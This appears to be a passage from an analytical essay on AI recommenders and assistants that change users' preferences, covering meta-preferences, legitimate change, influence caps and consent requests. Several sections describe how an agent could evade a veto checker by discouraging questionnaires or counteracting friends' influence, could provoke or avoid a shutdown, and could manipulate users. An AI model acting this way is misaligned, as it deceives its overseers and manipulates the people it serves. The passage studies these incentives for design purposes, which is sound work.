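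| Objective | Bob | Poet | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | converts him | leaves him alone | news, then clickbait last | nudges |
| Final preferences | converts him | pushes him into poetry | news | nudges |
| Initial preferences | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | clickbait | leaves her alone |
| Preferences without the system | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | clickbait | leaves her alone |
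| Current step only | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | clickbait | leaves her alone |
| No influence allowed | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news | leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news | leaves her alone |

An agent that follows either of the last two rules avoids every harm in the table by never doing anything, so as a trainer it would be useless to Diana. ParetoUD may also become more restrictive as a system becomes more persuasive. Bob the conspiracy theorist can veto the system's plans even though he exists only if the system creates him. If a more capable system could turn Bob into other people too, each of them would also have a veto.

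### The same numbers with a different story

Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired. A nudge gives her energy, and she then approves of nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll's team gave this example the same numbers as Bob's. Tired Diana values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100, while energetic Diana values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

Many people think the system should leave Bob alone but that a nudge might be good for Diana. If they are right, no objective that depends only on these numbers can be right in both cases. Even knowing a person's preferences at every moment, and exactly how they change, doesn't settle whether a change is good. Penalties and rewards for preference change therefore need some other standard for judging which changes are good.

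### Candidates for a standard of good change

One possible standard for judging the changes an agent foresees is what people want their preferences to be. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) defines a *meta-preference* as a preference about another preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also have wishes about their future tastes, such as wishing they liked mushrooms. They also care about how their preferences change. Most welcome changes that come from learning and experience, but object to someone else changing their preferences without permission.

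Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so neither indifference nor a penalty on unnatural shifts is enough. Their standard could distinguish the two examples if Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist and Diana wants to be someone who exercises. The dynamic-reward model doesn't directly express such wishes, or meta-preferences, which is a stated limitation. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the user's tastes with apparent permission.

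Meta-preferences can also block changes that would be good for people. Krueger, whose experiments on hidden incentives were described earlier, argues that preferences should remain open to good arguments. Someone may wish never to change their politics, but a system that enforced this wish would shield them from evidence as well as manipulation. A penalty on the size of a change has the same fault, because it treats a good argument and a trick alike if both move an opinion by 20 points.

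This suggests that the standard should depend on how a change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. It argues that designers need to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell which kind it is. For example, later answers deserve more weight if people have thought more carefully about the information in front of them. But an agent rewarded for changing minds with good arguments would also be rewarded for bad arguments that its graders mistake for good ones.

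A related standard is whether people endorse a change on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes such endorsement among its conditions for acceptable influence, alongside coherence, a sound basis in knowledge and protection from manipulation. The answer depends on when people are asked. Bob endorses his conversion afterwards, and tired Diana refuses the nudge beforehand. Some philosophers appeal to the judgement of an ideally informed and impartial version of the person, but Carroll's team doubts that anyone could reach that state to give feedback. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

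In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose protecting people's long-term control over their own lives as a separate objective, because a system that aims to satisfy people's intentions can succeed by changing those intentions. In their simulations, an AI changed people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences.

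A small, steady influence can eventually move an opinion further than larger random ones. Suppose other influences move a person's opinion by 1 point a day in random directions, while an app pushes it 0.05 points a day in one direction. After a year, the random influences will typically have moved the opinion about 19 points from where it started, and the app will have moved it about 18. After ten years, the figures are about 60 and 183.

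Mitelut and colleagues suggest fixed limits on an AI's influence over values. But protecting people's options does not settle which changes are good, since Bob may have as many options after his conversion as before. There may also be no precise standard. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's intuitive distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent because it rests on mistaken intuitions about free will.

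### The value judgements inside indifference

Defenders of indifference can say that their designs avoid this argument because they don't have to rank people's possible preferences. But the designer still has to choose a default and decide which variables to protect. A random recommender is a convenient default, but it doesn't reproduce how people lived before recommenders existed. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that a system that structures people's interactions is never neutral, because tools, habits and companions already shape what people want.

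Choosing which variables to protect raises a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. If designers protect a user's values but not their short-term wants, a food-delivery app can gain by making someone who values their health crave chips every evening. Protecting short-term wants too would remove that gain, but also any gain from interesting the person in vegetables.

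The question is harder for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. If millions of assistants keep serving their users' initial values, they may slow a change that the society needs.

Both approaches therefore contain value judgements, but mistakes in them have different effects. Suppose designers reward a recommender for making users better informed, and measure this with a quiz. The recommender is then rewarded for anything that raises quiz scores, including making users so anxious that they check the news all day. A stronger search will find more changes of this kind. An indifferent recommender with a badly chosen default serves preferences that people might have had, but it isn't rewarded for giving them those preferences.

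An indifferent agent can also make mistakes, some of which require no clever search, as the clickbait example shows. Giving weight to a change seems most reasonable when almost everyone agrees it is harmful and designers can measure it well, as with lost trust in a news app. Indifference is easier to defend for political opinions, where people disagree about what counts as an improvement, particularly if the system searches hard.

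### A veto on large forecast changes

A mixed design keeps preference changes out of the score but blocks any plan whose forecast change is too large. Kanwal and Tran propose capping forecast influence, relative to a baseline, at each step and in total. The total cap is necessary because small pushes in one direction add up.

A veto on plans that change users is more reliable when the score is indifferent to those changes. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 plans by score, and a separate checker goes down the list and accepts the first plan it predicts will cause little change. The checker misses one large change in fifty. If the score counts real clicks, plans that change users may fill the top of the list. If the top 100 plans all cause large changes, and the checker's errors are independent, it will wrongly accept one of them with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the score is instead indifferent,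 and one plan in twenty causes a large change by accident, the accepted plan will cause a large change only about 0.1% of the time.

The second figure assumes that high scores and large changes are unrelated. This assumption fails for a predictor that relies on skill, as in the flaming mace example. A veto added to such a predictor would have to reject nearly as many bad plans as a veto added to a click-maximiser.

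The veto can also give the agent a reason to steer the user. In the earlier example, five dog posts scored 1.16 and five cat posts 0.97, but the dog posts changed the user's view of dogs in city flats. If a veto blocks the dog posts, the agent could gain 0.19 by making the checker underestimate that change. If the checker relies on a questionnaire, the agent gains from posts that discourage users from answering it. If the checker counts changes from every source, the agent gains by counteracting the influence of the user's friends, which keeps the total change under the limit.

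In a comment on *stop button towards a causal solution*, a reader raises the similar problem of how people's wish to shut a system down can guide the system without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent that wish. A system that scores better when people stop it has an incentive to frighten them first. Similarly, an agent has an incentive to avoid a veto if the fallback plan scores lower than the blocked one, and to provoke a veto if the fallback scores higher.

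Designers can remove this incentive by scoring every plan as if no veto existed, much as Holtman's agent plans in a world where its stop button does nothing. The agent then gains nothing by fooling the checker, but it also doesn't learn to propose acceptable plans. If engineers retrain it on the plans that passed, or keep the version with the fewest vetoes, they reward evasion again. The filters in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had a similar effect.

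Even a perfectly enforced limit would block some good changes. A patient who learns from a chatbot that a feared vaccine is safe may change their mind a great deal in one conversation. To allow this, the designers would have to give the checker a standard for which large changes are good, and indifference was supposed to avoid the need for one.

### Reporting the forecast to people

Designers can also have people make this decision instead of the agent. Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest showing a recommender's designers how it would change users' preferences, so that they can investigate large changes before release. The recommender doesn't train on these forecasts, so training doesn't reward it for influencing them. But if a company compares twenty versions and releases the one with the smallest forecast change, it will tend to pick a version whose effects the forecasting model underestimates.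 Comparing the forecast with what happens to a small group of real users would catch some of these errors.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could forecast how a post would change someone should first ask whether they are comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. This would let Diana accept a nudge and Bob refuse conspiracy videos. But people can consent to changes they will regret, as Derek, the reluctant poet, probably would if asked about becoming one.

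An agent that scores better when users consent can also gain by wording its requests persuasively. Designers could have a separate program write the requests in a fixed format and give the agent no credit for agreement. The forecast could also be self-fulfilling. Nobody can answer a consent request before each of several hundred posts a day, so users would have to give general permissions in advance.

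Ashton and Franklin's other suggestion requires less of users. The recommender could show them the tastes it has inferred and the past choices it inferred them from. A user who sees that the system has classed them as a fan of 1970s musicals can say whether that is right, and if it isn't, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. This works without a forecast, but users learn of a change in their tastes only after it has begun.
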